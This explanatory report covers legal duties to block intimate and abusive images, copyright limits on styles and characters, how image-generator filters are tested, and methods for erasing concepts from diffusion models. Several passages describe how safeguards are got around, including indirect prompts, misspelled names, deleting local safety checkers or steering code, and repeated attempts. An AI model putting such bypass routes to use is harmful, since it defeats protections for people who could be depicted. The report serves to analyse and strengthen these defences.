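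The law therefore requires a general image service to make a reasonable effort to prevent forbidden pictures. A single one doesn't prove a breach, but the effort has to work. Under the regulation's introductory text, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures, including when users try foreseeable tricks. A provider would struggle to show this without test results. The regulation doesn't state how low the likelihood must be or which test to use.

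It also leaves the choice of safeguard open. The examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, and acting on complaints. Only a system meant for making intimate pictures needs a specific safeguard, which is a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

The EU ban defines intimate parts narrowly, as genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes realistic pictures of a partly nude person that reveal none of these. Pictures that put a stranger in a bikini, like those users made with Grok in January, would usually not be covered. A picture of someone in underwear could be criminal in England but fall outside the EU ban. The ban also does not prohibit cartoonish bodies, nudes of people nobody could identify, most medical uses or pictures that remove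 a hijab.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. In June, a national regulator told the outlet that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and its AI Office would divide enforcement. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

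| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US removal duty | Platforms for users' content | An outcome within 48 hours, plus reasonable efforts against copies | 19 May 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Assessment of risks and reasonable measures against them | Before the Grok case |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | Users | An outcome: no such picture | 6 February 2026 |
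| UK offence on intimate image generators | Makers and suppliers of tools | No such tool, unless they took all reasonable steps against misuse | 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Makers, holders and suppliers | An outcome: no such tool | Not yet in late July 2026 |
| UK age checks for pornography | Services that can generate it | A particular safeguard | 2025 |
| EU ban, general image systems | Providers | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
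| EU ban, systems intended for intimate images | Providers | A particular safeguard: proof of consent | 2 December 2026 |

### Why copyright treats a style differently from a character

Copyright protects particular works, such as a painting or film, but not a way of painting. The TRIPS agreement, which binds nearly every trading nation, extends copyright to "expressions and not to ideas", and US law has a similar rule. Painters learn from one another, and if Monet had owned loose brushwork and outdoor light, the other Impressionists would have needed his permission to use them. Van Gogh's paintings are out of copyright, so a service may imitate particular works, such as his sunflower paintings, as well as his style.

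The boundary is less clear when a picture copies other parts of a work along with its style. In 1987 a federal court in New York found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, a view of the world from Manhattan. The judge called style "one ingredient of expression", but the poster had also copied details of Steinberg's buildings and the arrangement of the scene. Some illustrators want the law to protect style on its own. The US Copyright Office considered their concerns in a 2024 report on digital replicas and advised against including style in new legislation at that time.

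A character can be protected as part of the works in which it appears. US courts require the character to be distinctive and to keep recognisable traits from one appearance to the next, and in 2015 a court found that the Batmobile met this test. So if a user asks for "a cheerful mouse in the style of a 1930s cartoon" and the picture shows a modern Mickey Mouse, the provider may have copied protected expression, even though the user asked for a style.

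#### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London for training on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the pictures that the model produced. Stability had used a filter to block the prompts in question, so Getty already had much of what it could have won on that claim, without any change to the model.

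In its remaining copyright claim, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability had imported this copy into the UK. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark finding, over generated pictures that carried versions of its watermarks. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on the infringing copy.

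If weights are not a copy, UK copyright law gives a provider little reason to erase anything from them, as long as its filters catch infringing results. If they can be a copy, a filter may not be enough, because the copy would exist even if no user generated an image. A Munich court took the second view a week after the London judgment, finding that OpenAI's language models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The two rulings may be less opposed than they seem, because the case for finding a copy is stronger when a model can output lyrics word for word than when it can't reproduce photographs. Neither ruling concerned an artist's style, and the reasoning in both depends on copies of particular works.

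#### The film studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints set pictures from Midjourney beside film stills of characters such as Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman. The studios objected to Midjourney training on their work as well as to the pictures it generated. Disney and Universal also argued that Midjourney already had technical measures against violence and nudity, and could have used similar ones to protect their characters but chose not to. Midjourney answered that training on the films was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

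These arguments show that removing one concept can be used as evidence about another. A company that successfully blocks nudity has shown that it can block some content, but blocking a character who appears without being named in the prompt is harder than the complaint suggests. The studios could point to specific characters, so they did not need to claim that anyone owns the look of computer-animated films. A painter without a recurring character must usually show that a generated picture is too close to one of her own.

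### Which removals are compulsory

Providers have the least choice about sexual images of children and realistic intimate images of identifiable people. Even for these images, most duties on a general service concern its safeguards, and a provider can meet them with filters that work well enough. None of these laws requires a hosted service to erase nudity from its model. The EU regulation lets providers develop models that are technically capable of producing such images, but restricts how they put those models on the market.

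The publisher of an open-weight model can't rely on a filter that users can delete with one line of code, and it is doubtful whether deleting it counts as a "significant technical modification". If it doesn't, cleaned training data or erasure from the weights may be the only safeguards that reliably prevent the forbidden pictures. But the EU rule also allows for differences in how providers release their systems, with open-source releases as an example, so regulators could accept weaker safeguards from such a publisher.

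Protected characters are an intermediate case, because copyright law gives their owners a claim over particular pictures, but the provider decides whether to respond by adding a filter, obtaining a licence or defending itself in court.

Providers can mostly choose whether to remove general nudity, classical art, swimwear pictures of invented adults, painters' styles, and objects such as churches and tench, subject to age checks where they apply. OpenAI went beyond what copyright law required when it refused to imitate living artists, and it could withdraw that rule at any time. An app store or a large customer may insist on stricter removal than any of these laws require. Such terms are often private, so outsiders have only the provider's own description of what it has removed.

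## How do filters around the model work, and how much do they let through?

Hosted services rely heavily on filters because a provider can add or change one without retraining its image model. OpenAI has published detailed test results for the filters around ChatGPT's image generator. These filters check the user's request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished picture. Each check uses different information, so each misses different things.

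### How a filter reaches a decision

The older kind of filter is a classifier that developers train on thousands of labelled examples. It gives each picture or request a score, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the provider. Suppose a nudity classifier gives a pornographic picture 0.98, a dimly lit nude 0.60 and a beach photograph 0.40. A threshold of 0.90 lets the dimly lit nude through, while a threshold of 0.30 blocks it but also blocks the beach photograph.

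Two measures describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of rule-breaking pictures that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that actually break the rules. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A provider that publishes only recall can therefore look good by blocking almost everything, including pictures that users are allowed to request.

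A newer kind of filter is a language model that reads the provider's written policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI uses one that can also interpret pictures, and has released related text models called gpt-oss-safeguard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, a company using these models can change its policy without retraining them, and can read the model's reasoning for each decision. To ban pictures in Van Gogh's style, a provider could add a paragraph to its policy instead of labelling thousands of paintings.

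OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test of this approach in which models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The safeguard models and OpenAI's internal version both beat gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, which surprised OpenAI because the safeguard models are small. The test used text, so it is weak evidence about how well such a filter judges pictures.

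### The three checks in order

The first filter checks the request. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), text classifiers did this, and by Images 2.5 OpenAI had replaced them with a language model. Blocking a request at this stage saves the computation needed to generate an image. But the filter checks only the text, so it can miss an indirect prompt, which leads to the concept without naming it. It also can't predict everything the image model will add. A request for "a Renaissance goddess rising from the sea" doesn't mention nudity, but a model trained on Botticelli's paintings may well produce a nude figure.

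The second check covers uploaded pictures. Generation stops if OpenAI's monitor finds a violation in the picture or the accompanying text. The monitor can recognise a photograph of a child or a request to undress someone, but it cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed to the edit.

Services can detect known images of child abuse with a more exact tool called hash matching. A program reduces each uploaded picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of pictures investigators have already identified. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which include AI-generated material. Hash matching can find only copies of known pictures, so it is of little use for checking what an image model has just generated.

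The third check examines the finished picture. It is the only check on what the user would receive, so it can catch a forbidden result even if the request was innocent. But it cannot determine facts that lie outside the picture, such as whether a realistic portrait of an unknown woman in her underwear shows an invented person or the user's neighbour. It can also miss a small or partly hidden detail.

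OpenAI uses the same monitor to enforce a special policy on biological weapons, and it built a set of 772 images to test it. It reported only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its similar filters for text. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of biological misuse after users have received their pictures, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts involved.

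Early filters were much simpler. The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 used only the finished picture, which it converted into a CLIP embedding and compared with a fixed set of embeddings for sexual concepts. If any match was too close, it replaced the picture with a black one. The set had no entries for violence, so a gory picture could pass. Anyone who ran the model on their own computer could also switch the checker off.

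Providers can set different filters for each product that uses the same model, so test results for ChatGPT don't automatically apply to another company's site running that model. In *Do your third-party models such as GPT Image 2 have stricter content* (txiawd, 2026), a user of Adobe's forum complained in April 2026 that Adobe's site blocked pictures that OpenAI's own site produced normally. In *API Issue*, a developer reported that OpenAI's programming interface, even with moderation set to "low", rejected requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. Each is a single complaint, and another forum member suggested that text in the Adobe user's reference picture had caused the problem.

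### One test, two very different percentages

To test the filters around Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and used an automated grader to classify which of the resulting pictures broke the rules. It then worked out which of those each filter would have caught. OpenAI tested both the standard "instant" mode and "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws.

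| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0% of all pictures) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating pictures caught by the image check | 598 (87.3% of violating pictures) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating pictures caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating pictures caught by the request check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
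| Violating pictures missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes | 3,085 (99.1% of all pictures) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

In instant mode, the image check caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures and left 87. The request check caught 60 of those 87, so the two together caught 658 and missed 27. Whether this is a good result depends on the denominator, the number by which one divides those 27 misses:

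- 27 / 3,112 = 0.9% of all pictures, so 99.1% of outcomes were safe
- 27 / 685 = 3.9% of violating pictures, so combined recall was 96.1%.

Both percentages are correct. The first measures the whole system's result on these prompts, and the second measures how well the filters worked. Most of the 99.1% isn't due to the filters, because 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures didn't break the rules in the first place.

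The safe-outcome figure is also easy to inflate with harmless prompts. If OpenAI had added 10,000 prompts for churches and sunsets, and none had produced a violation, the same 27 misses would have given a score of 99.8%, while recall would have stayed at 96.1%. Recall is therefore the more useful figure for judging a filter, but estimating how often a certain kind of user gets a forbidden picture requires the rate for that user's kind of request.

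A rate of 0.9% per prompt also matters more for people who keep trying. If each new prompt had the same independent chance of getting through as those in OpenAI's test, a user would have a 50% chance of getting a forbidden picture after about 80 prompts. A filter that checks each request separately can't stop someone from trying again, but suspending their account can, long before they reach 80 prompts.

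#### Why two checks are better than one

The two checks overlap a lot. In instant mode, both caught 469 of the violating pictures, the image check alone caught 129, and the request check alone caught 60. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 20 pictures. Both actually missed 27, which suggests that a few cases were hard for both, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

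Estimating a system's strength by multiplying the miss rates of its filters can understate how much gets through. The image check misses 12.7% and the request check misses 22.8%, which multiply to 2.9%, but OpenAI measured 3.9%. Multiplying is accurate only when the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Two filters that apply the same policy, and perhaps come from similar training, may well miss some of the same cases.

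The grader could also miss the same kinds of forbidden picture as the filters. Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes random mistakes but not a consistent misreading of the policy. A forbidden picture that both the grader and the filters fail to recognise counts as safe and is not among the 27.

#### Why thinking mode missed more and was just as safe

The filters missed 12.5% of violating pictures in thinking mode, about three times the share in instant mode. The share of safe outcomes was still practically the same, because thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. For example, such a system might respond to a request for a gory battle by drawing the battle without the wounds.

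The pictures that still broke the rules were probably the less obvious cases. The request check caught fewer than half of them, compared with 77.2% in instant mode, which is consistent with their prompts looking fairly harmless. So recall can fall without the filters getting worse, because the pictures are harder to catch.

The 6,944 pictures behind the thinking-mode figures also came from only 3,112 prompts. The first run produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again. A single difficult prompt could therefore account for several of the 58 misses.

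### The results for Images 2.5

In September 2026 OpenAI published results for the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. This time it sorted each prompt's outcome into three groups: the system generated a safe picture, the filters blocked the request or picture, or the system would have shown an unsafe picture.

| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe picture shown | Flare: unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0: unsafe picture shown |
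|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
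| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Only 10.4% of prompts for sexual content led to a safe picture from Sunburst, compared with 87.7% for hate. The filters stopped nearly all the rest, so the low figure of 0.52% depends on blocking and does not show that the image model lacks the concept of nudity. Nor does it prove that the model would have drawn a sexual picture for every blocked prompt, because the filters block some prompts before the model receives them. The figures are what one would expect from a model that can draw nudity behind an effective filter, and they offer no assurance about what the model would produce without that filter.

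The wrongdoing category has the opposite problem. The filters missed more than a fifth of the cases that needed blocking, compared with about 0.6% for sexual content. They blocked only 10.2% of the prompts and let an unsafe picture through for 2.86%. The overall result still looks respectable because Sunburst generated a safe picture for the other 86.9%. One likely reason for the misses is that a forged document or a set of instructions may look like any other page of text, while bare skin is visible in a picture.

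These shares probably overstate how much the filters catch. OpenAI's "blocked" group includes every prompt that the filters stopped, and some of those might have produced harmless pictures. Excluding those prompts would reduce the number of correct blocks but leave the number of misses unchanged.

The September results also show why figures from different tests are hard to compare. Images 2.0 let an unsafe picture through on 0.9% of prompts in April, in instant mode, but on 1.64% in September. OpenAI may have used harder prompts, a different grader or another configuration of the product, so the increase doesn't mean that the filters became weaker. Comparing Images 2.0 with its successors within the September test is much more informative, because all the models were given the same prompts.

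### How much a small test can show

Even within one test, a difference between two percentages may come from chance. The prompts are a sample of the requests users could send, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. This sampling error is largest when the test is small or failures are rare.

OpenAI notes that the number of prompts varies between categories and affects the precision of the results, but it gives only percentages. For sexual content, the smallest number of prompts that fits all nine published percentages is 193. With 193 prompts, Sunburst's results would be 20 safe pictures, 172 blocks and one unsafe picture, since 1/193 is 0.52%. The sample size is inferred, and a multiple such as 386 would also fit.

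If there were 193 prompts, the 0.52% figure comes from one picture. The 95% interval, a standard range of true failure rates that fit the result, is roughly 0.01% to 2.9%. The upper end is 2.9% because at that true rate, a test of 193 prompts would produce one failure or none only about 2.5% of the time, and even less often at higher rates. With 386 prompts and two failures, the interval would be narrower, from about 0.06% to 1.9%.

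Images 2.0 had a rate of 2.07% for sexual content, which would be four pictures out of 193. Sunburst's rate of 0.52% is four times lower, but the difference is only three pictures. OpenAI tested such differences with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which one model failed and the other did not. If the models were equally good, each of these prompts would be like a coin toss. Even if Images 2.0 also failed on the one prompt that Sunburst failed, only three tosses remain, and three tosses all land the same way by luck a quarter of the time.

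OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown to users, in any category or overall. The only significant changes were in how often the models generated safe pictures and how often the filters blocked something. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 77.0% of all prompts, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0. The evidence suggests that the new models generate slightly fewer violating pictures, but it doesn't show that users receive fewer of them.

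#### When a test finds no failures

Sunburst and Flare let through no extremist pictures, but a score of 0.00% doesn't show that the problem is solved, because the test may have been small. The percentages in this category fit a test of only 39 prompts (again an inference, and the number could be a multiple of 39). If there were 39, the baseline's 2.56% was a single picture.

A simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

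p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 39 prompts it gives 3/39, or 7.7% (the exact answer is 7.4%), so a system that failed on about one extremist prompt in thirteen could still have passed this test by luck. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a provider would need to test about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

The April results are more reliable because the counts are larger. The 95% interval for the share of violating pictures that the filters missed is about 2.6% to 5.7% in instant mode and 9.6% to 15.9% in thinking mode. The repeated prompts make the second range somewhat too narrow, but the gap between the modes is still unlikely to be due to chance.

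Intervals of this kind don't correct for a test set that differs from real use. OpenAI states that its test prompts don't represent normal traffic, so multiplying 0.9% by the 4 billion pictures people make each week wouldn't give the number of forbidden ones. Estimating that number requires knowing what share of pictures would break the rules without filters. If it were one in 10,000, there would be 400,000 violating pictures a week, and filters that missed 3.9% of them would let through about 16,000. The true share could be far higher or lower, but at this scale even filters with very good recall could let through many violating pictures.

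New features can also make earlier results out of date. When OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, it added short animations, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version. Filtering animations is harder than filtering still pictures, because something forbidden may appear for only a few frames, and a movement can be sexual even when no single frame is. The September results for Images 2.5 therefore can't replace a test of animations.

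### A classifier for images of child abuse

Since hash matching can't recognise new pictures, services need a classifier to find child sexual abuse material that nobody has identified before. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for such a classifier, describing how it works and performs. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has approved. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any such classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, had connected the classifier to its own product, so it had an interest in the launch.

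These classifiers are unusually hard to develop and test because possessing the pictures is a crime in most countries. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate its classifier on restricted material from past cases. The classifier separately signals whether a picture may be AI-generated.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded pictures than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so precision would be 38% rather than 20%. Human reviewers would have much less to check, and fewer innocent users would be falsely accused.

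Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results that sound comparable but measure different things:

- fal, which runs image models for other companies, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is a measure of precision.
- SafetyKit said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall.
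- invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.

The 90% for drawings and the 72% for other pictures don't show that the classifier works better on drawings, because the first is a share of abusive cases and the second is a share of flags.

Precision also depends heavily on how rare abusive pictures are. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains why precision can be very different on a test set and in real traffic. In an invented example, a classifier catches 90% of abusive pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with 500 of each, it flags 450 abusive pictures and 5 harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. On a million uploads of which 100 are abusive, the same classifier still catches 90% of the abusive pictures, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision falls below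 1%. Human reviewers then have to pick out the few abusive pictures from thousands of false alarms. OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC, a condition that ROOST attributes to the sensitivity of the material.

A single recall figure can also hide large differences between groups of victims. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight the results by race in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so it was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black.

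Sampling error probably doesn't explain a gap this large unless the group was very small. Even with only 100 images, the 95% interval around 61% would run from about 51% to 71%. The test images may still differ from those that services receive, and Rodriguez and colleagues say their warning applies only if the test set is realistic. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to find. ROOST reports that the classifier was also weaker on the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not tested it on video.

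A provider could respond to such a gap by lowering the threshold, but this would send more harmless pictures to reviewers. Collecting more varied training material is harder than usual because OpenAI depends on other organisations for access to it. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Camille François of ROOST, credit OpenAI for publishing the result but want it to investigate the cause and show improvement.

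Other companies, including Google, offer classifiers for the same purpose. Google's Content Safety API ranks pictures by how urgently a person should review them. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the other developers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers have smaller or larger gaps. ROOST has begun independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of these tools.

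## How is a concept removed from the model itself?

Filters leave the image model unchanged. To remove a concept from the model itself, a developer has to change what the model learns, what its weights contain, or how it generates an image. The methods fall into four main families.

| Method | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | A picture collection and a detector | Discard flagged pictures, then train | A new model | The model combines concepts that remain |
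| Steering during sampling | A finished model and a description of the concept | Push each step away from the concept | The same weights, run by different code | Anyone who runs the model can delete the code |
| Fine-tuning | A finished model and the concept's name, sometimes with a substitute | Train the network further | Changed weights | Related content changes too |
| Closed-form editing | A finished model and lists of concepts to replace and to keep | Calculate new weights directly | Changed weights | Concepts on neither list move |

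### Leaving pictures out of the training data

The developer runs a detector over the training pictures, discards those it flags, and trains the model on the rest. Detectors miss some pictures, and training collections are huge. If 1% of a billion pictures were explicit and the detector caught 95% of them, 500,000 explicit pictures would remain.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in late 2022, is a well-known attempt to remove nudity from a model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that its developers filtered explicit images out of LAION, a collection of 5 billion web pictures, and that training took 150,000 GPU hours. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version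 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, counted body parts instead of pictures and tested the slightly later version 2.1. Their count fell by only a quarter, from 646 to 485, and most of the 485 were bellies, armpits and feet. In both tests, filtering reduced nudity but was far from removing it. The new models also used a different text encoder, so the filter may not explain the whole change. Users also complained that picture quality had dropped. The cause is hard to establish, because training a second model without the filter for comparison would be very expensive.

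Even a perfect detector wouldn't solve the problem, because image models can combine things they have only seen separately. A model can draw a church made of cheese even if its training data contains no such picture. Portnoff (2024) warns in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, written for the child-safety organisation Thorn, that a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may similarly be able to produce sexual images of children. To prevent this, a developer has to exclude either the pornography or the ordinary pictures of children from the training data, as well as the abusive pictures themselves.

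Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, told Thorn that it separates sexual content from pictures of children before training. It said that its detectors for sexual content were around 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age were less accurate. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes filtering training data with classifiers for unsafe content. The company also compared a subset of its data with lists of known abuse images and found no matches. OpenAI also filters its training data with classifiers.

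Filtering is also slow to correct, because a developer who discovers an unwanted concept after training can only filter it out by training the model again. The other three families of methods all start from a finished model.

### Steering the picture while it forms

Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference that a request makes to the network's noise prediction. Steering subtracts a second difference, the one that the unwanted concept makes:

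e_guided = e(x) + w[e(x,c) − e(x)] − b[e(x,n) − e(x)]

Here n is the embedding of the unwanted concept, and b sets how strongly to push away from it. In the earlier example of "a church in the style of Van Gogh", ordinary guidance turned the predictions without a request, 0.20 and 0.50, into 0.95 and 0.20. Suppose the prompt "Van Gogh" alone gives 0.26 and 0.50. The name raises the first number by 0.06 and leaves the second unchanged, so with b = 7.5 the new term subtracts 0.45 from the first number and nothing from the second. The result is 0.50 and 0.20. The push towards Van Gogh is weaker at the first point, and the second point stays the same because in this example it depends only on the church.

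Safe Latent Diffusion, an early method of this kind, applies such a correction only when the unfinished picture is moving towards the unwanted concept, so it does not affect unrelated requests.

One negative term can cover a narrow concept such as Van Gogh, but Cai and colleagues argue that it can't cover a broad one such as violence. Bloodshed, gunfights and riots look very different, so steering away from blood does little to prevent a picture of a riot. Their method, prototype guidance, therefore prepares several negative terms in advance. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept and a matching version of each without it, for example replacing "artistic nude silhouette" with "casual clothing". They generate pictures from both versions, measure how the pictures' CLIP embeddings differ, and sort the differences into clusters. Each cluster becomes a "prototype", which they convert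 into an artificial prompt to use as a negative term. When a user sends a request, the program subtracts the closest prototype's term, or nothing if no prototype is close enough.

SAFREE, another method that needs no training, also changes the request's embeddings. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, say it detects unsafe concepts among the embeddings and projects them away from the unsafe directions. In two dimensions, if (1,0) were the direction for nudity, projection would turn an embedding of (0.6,0.8) into (0,0.8).

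None of these methods changes the weights, so anyone who runs the model can restore ordinary guidance by setting b to zero. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, call such methods "trivially bypassed" for this reason. Users of a hosted service can't set b to zero, but the provider has to compute three predictions at every step instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs.

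### Fine-tuning the network away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, builds the steering into the weights. It needs only the concept's name and no pictures. The program makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other as follows:

1. The copy in training starts a picture from noise with the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway.
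2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once without.
3. The program combines the two predictions into a target, e(x) − h[e(x,c) − e(x)], where h sets the strength of the push.
4. It adjusts the copy in training so that its own prediction for "Van Gogh" moves closer to the target.

In the original experiments, this loop ran 1,000 times for each concept.

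The target follows from a statement about probabilities. The new model should make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^h

Take two pictures that the original model was equally likely to produce, and suppose it would attribute one to Van Gogh with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1. With h = 1, the new model should produce the first picture one-eighth as often as the second. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm, which shows the direction in which a picture becomes more likely, gives

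∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − h[∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

P(c) disappears because it doesn't depend on the picture. In a diffusion model, these gradients correspond to noise predictions, and replacing them with e(x) and e(x,c) gives the training target.

With h = 1, the target is the reversed prediction from the earlier example, 0.10 and 0.54, compared with 0.20 and 0.50 without a request. Ordinary guidance then strengthens the effect. If training leaves the prediction without a request unchanged, a scale of 7.5 gives −0.55 and 0.80, where the original model would have given 0.95 and 0.20. The same guidance code that used to exaggerate Van Gogh's style now steers the image further away from it, so there is no extra line of code that someone could delete to restore the style.

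The result depends on which layers the program trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's words enter the model, so it mostly affects prompts that contain the concept's name. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a car's appearance whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it. When they used ESD-u on Van Gogh, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

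The researchers also tested ESD on contemporary artists, including the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Kilian Eng. Participants rated the ESD pictures as less similar to the artists' real work than pictures from two steering methods. Participants also gave high similarity ratings to real pictures by other artists with related styles, which shows how subjective such judgements are.

ESD's training target specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to replace the concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. *CRCE* (2025) adds that ESD doesn't account for related concepts, either those that should be erased with the target or those that should stay. Both papers propose competing methods, but ESD's formula supports their criticism because the only concept it includes is the one to erase.

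### Fine-tuning towards a substitute

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced concept ablation, which requires the developer to name a replacement, called an anchor. To remove Grumpy Cat, a cat famous for its scowl, the researchers chose "cat" as the anchor, had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, and used the model to generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt, added noise to the pictures, and trained the network until its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" matched its prediction for "cat". In the notation used for ESD, the training target is e(x,a), where a is the anchor prompt.

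Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", this training could also worsen the network's images of ordinary cats. Kumari and colleagues therefore trained the network on normal cat prompts at the same time. For a style, they added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to prompts for ordinary paintings. Removing one concept took about five minutes.

They also tried changing only the word embeddings. This removed Van Gogh's style when his name was spelled correctly, but "Van Gough" still produced it. Training the cross-attention layers instead also covered small misspellings, but did slightly more damage to related concepts. *All but One* reports that ablation affects neighbouring concepts in any case.

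Both ESD and ablation train on the concept's name and close variants, but many other inputs can produce the same picture. Adversarial training searches for a prompt or embedding that still produces the concept, trains the network against it, and in some methods repeats the cycle. Receler builds this search into ESD's training. It inserts small modules after the cross-attention layers and limits the changes to the parts of the picture where the concept appears (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, 2026). STEREO first collects strong attacks, then trains against all of them in a single step.

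AdvUnlearn, a third adversarial method, can train different parts of the model. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resists attacks best when it trains the text encoder. Adversarial training blocks a wider range of inputs and so leaves fewer untouched, which probably contributes to STEREO's low score on unrelated requests in Lu and colleagues' tests.

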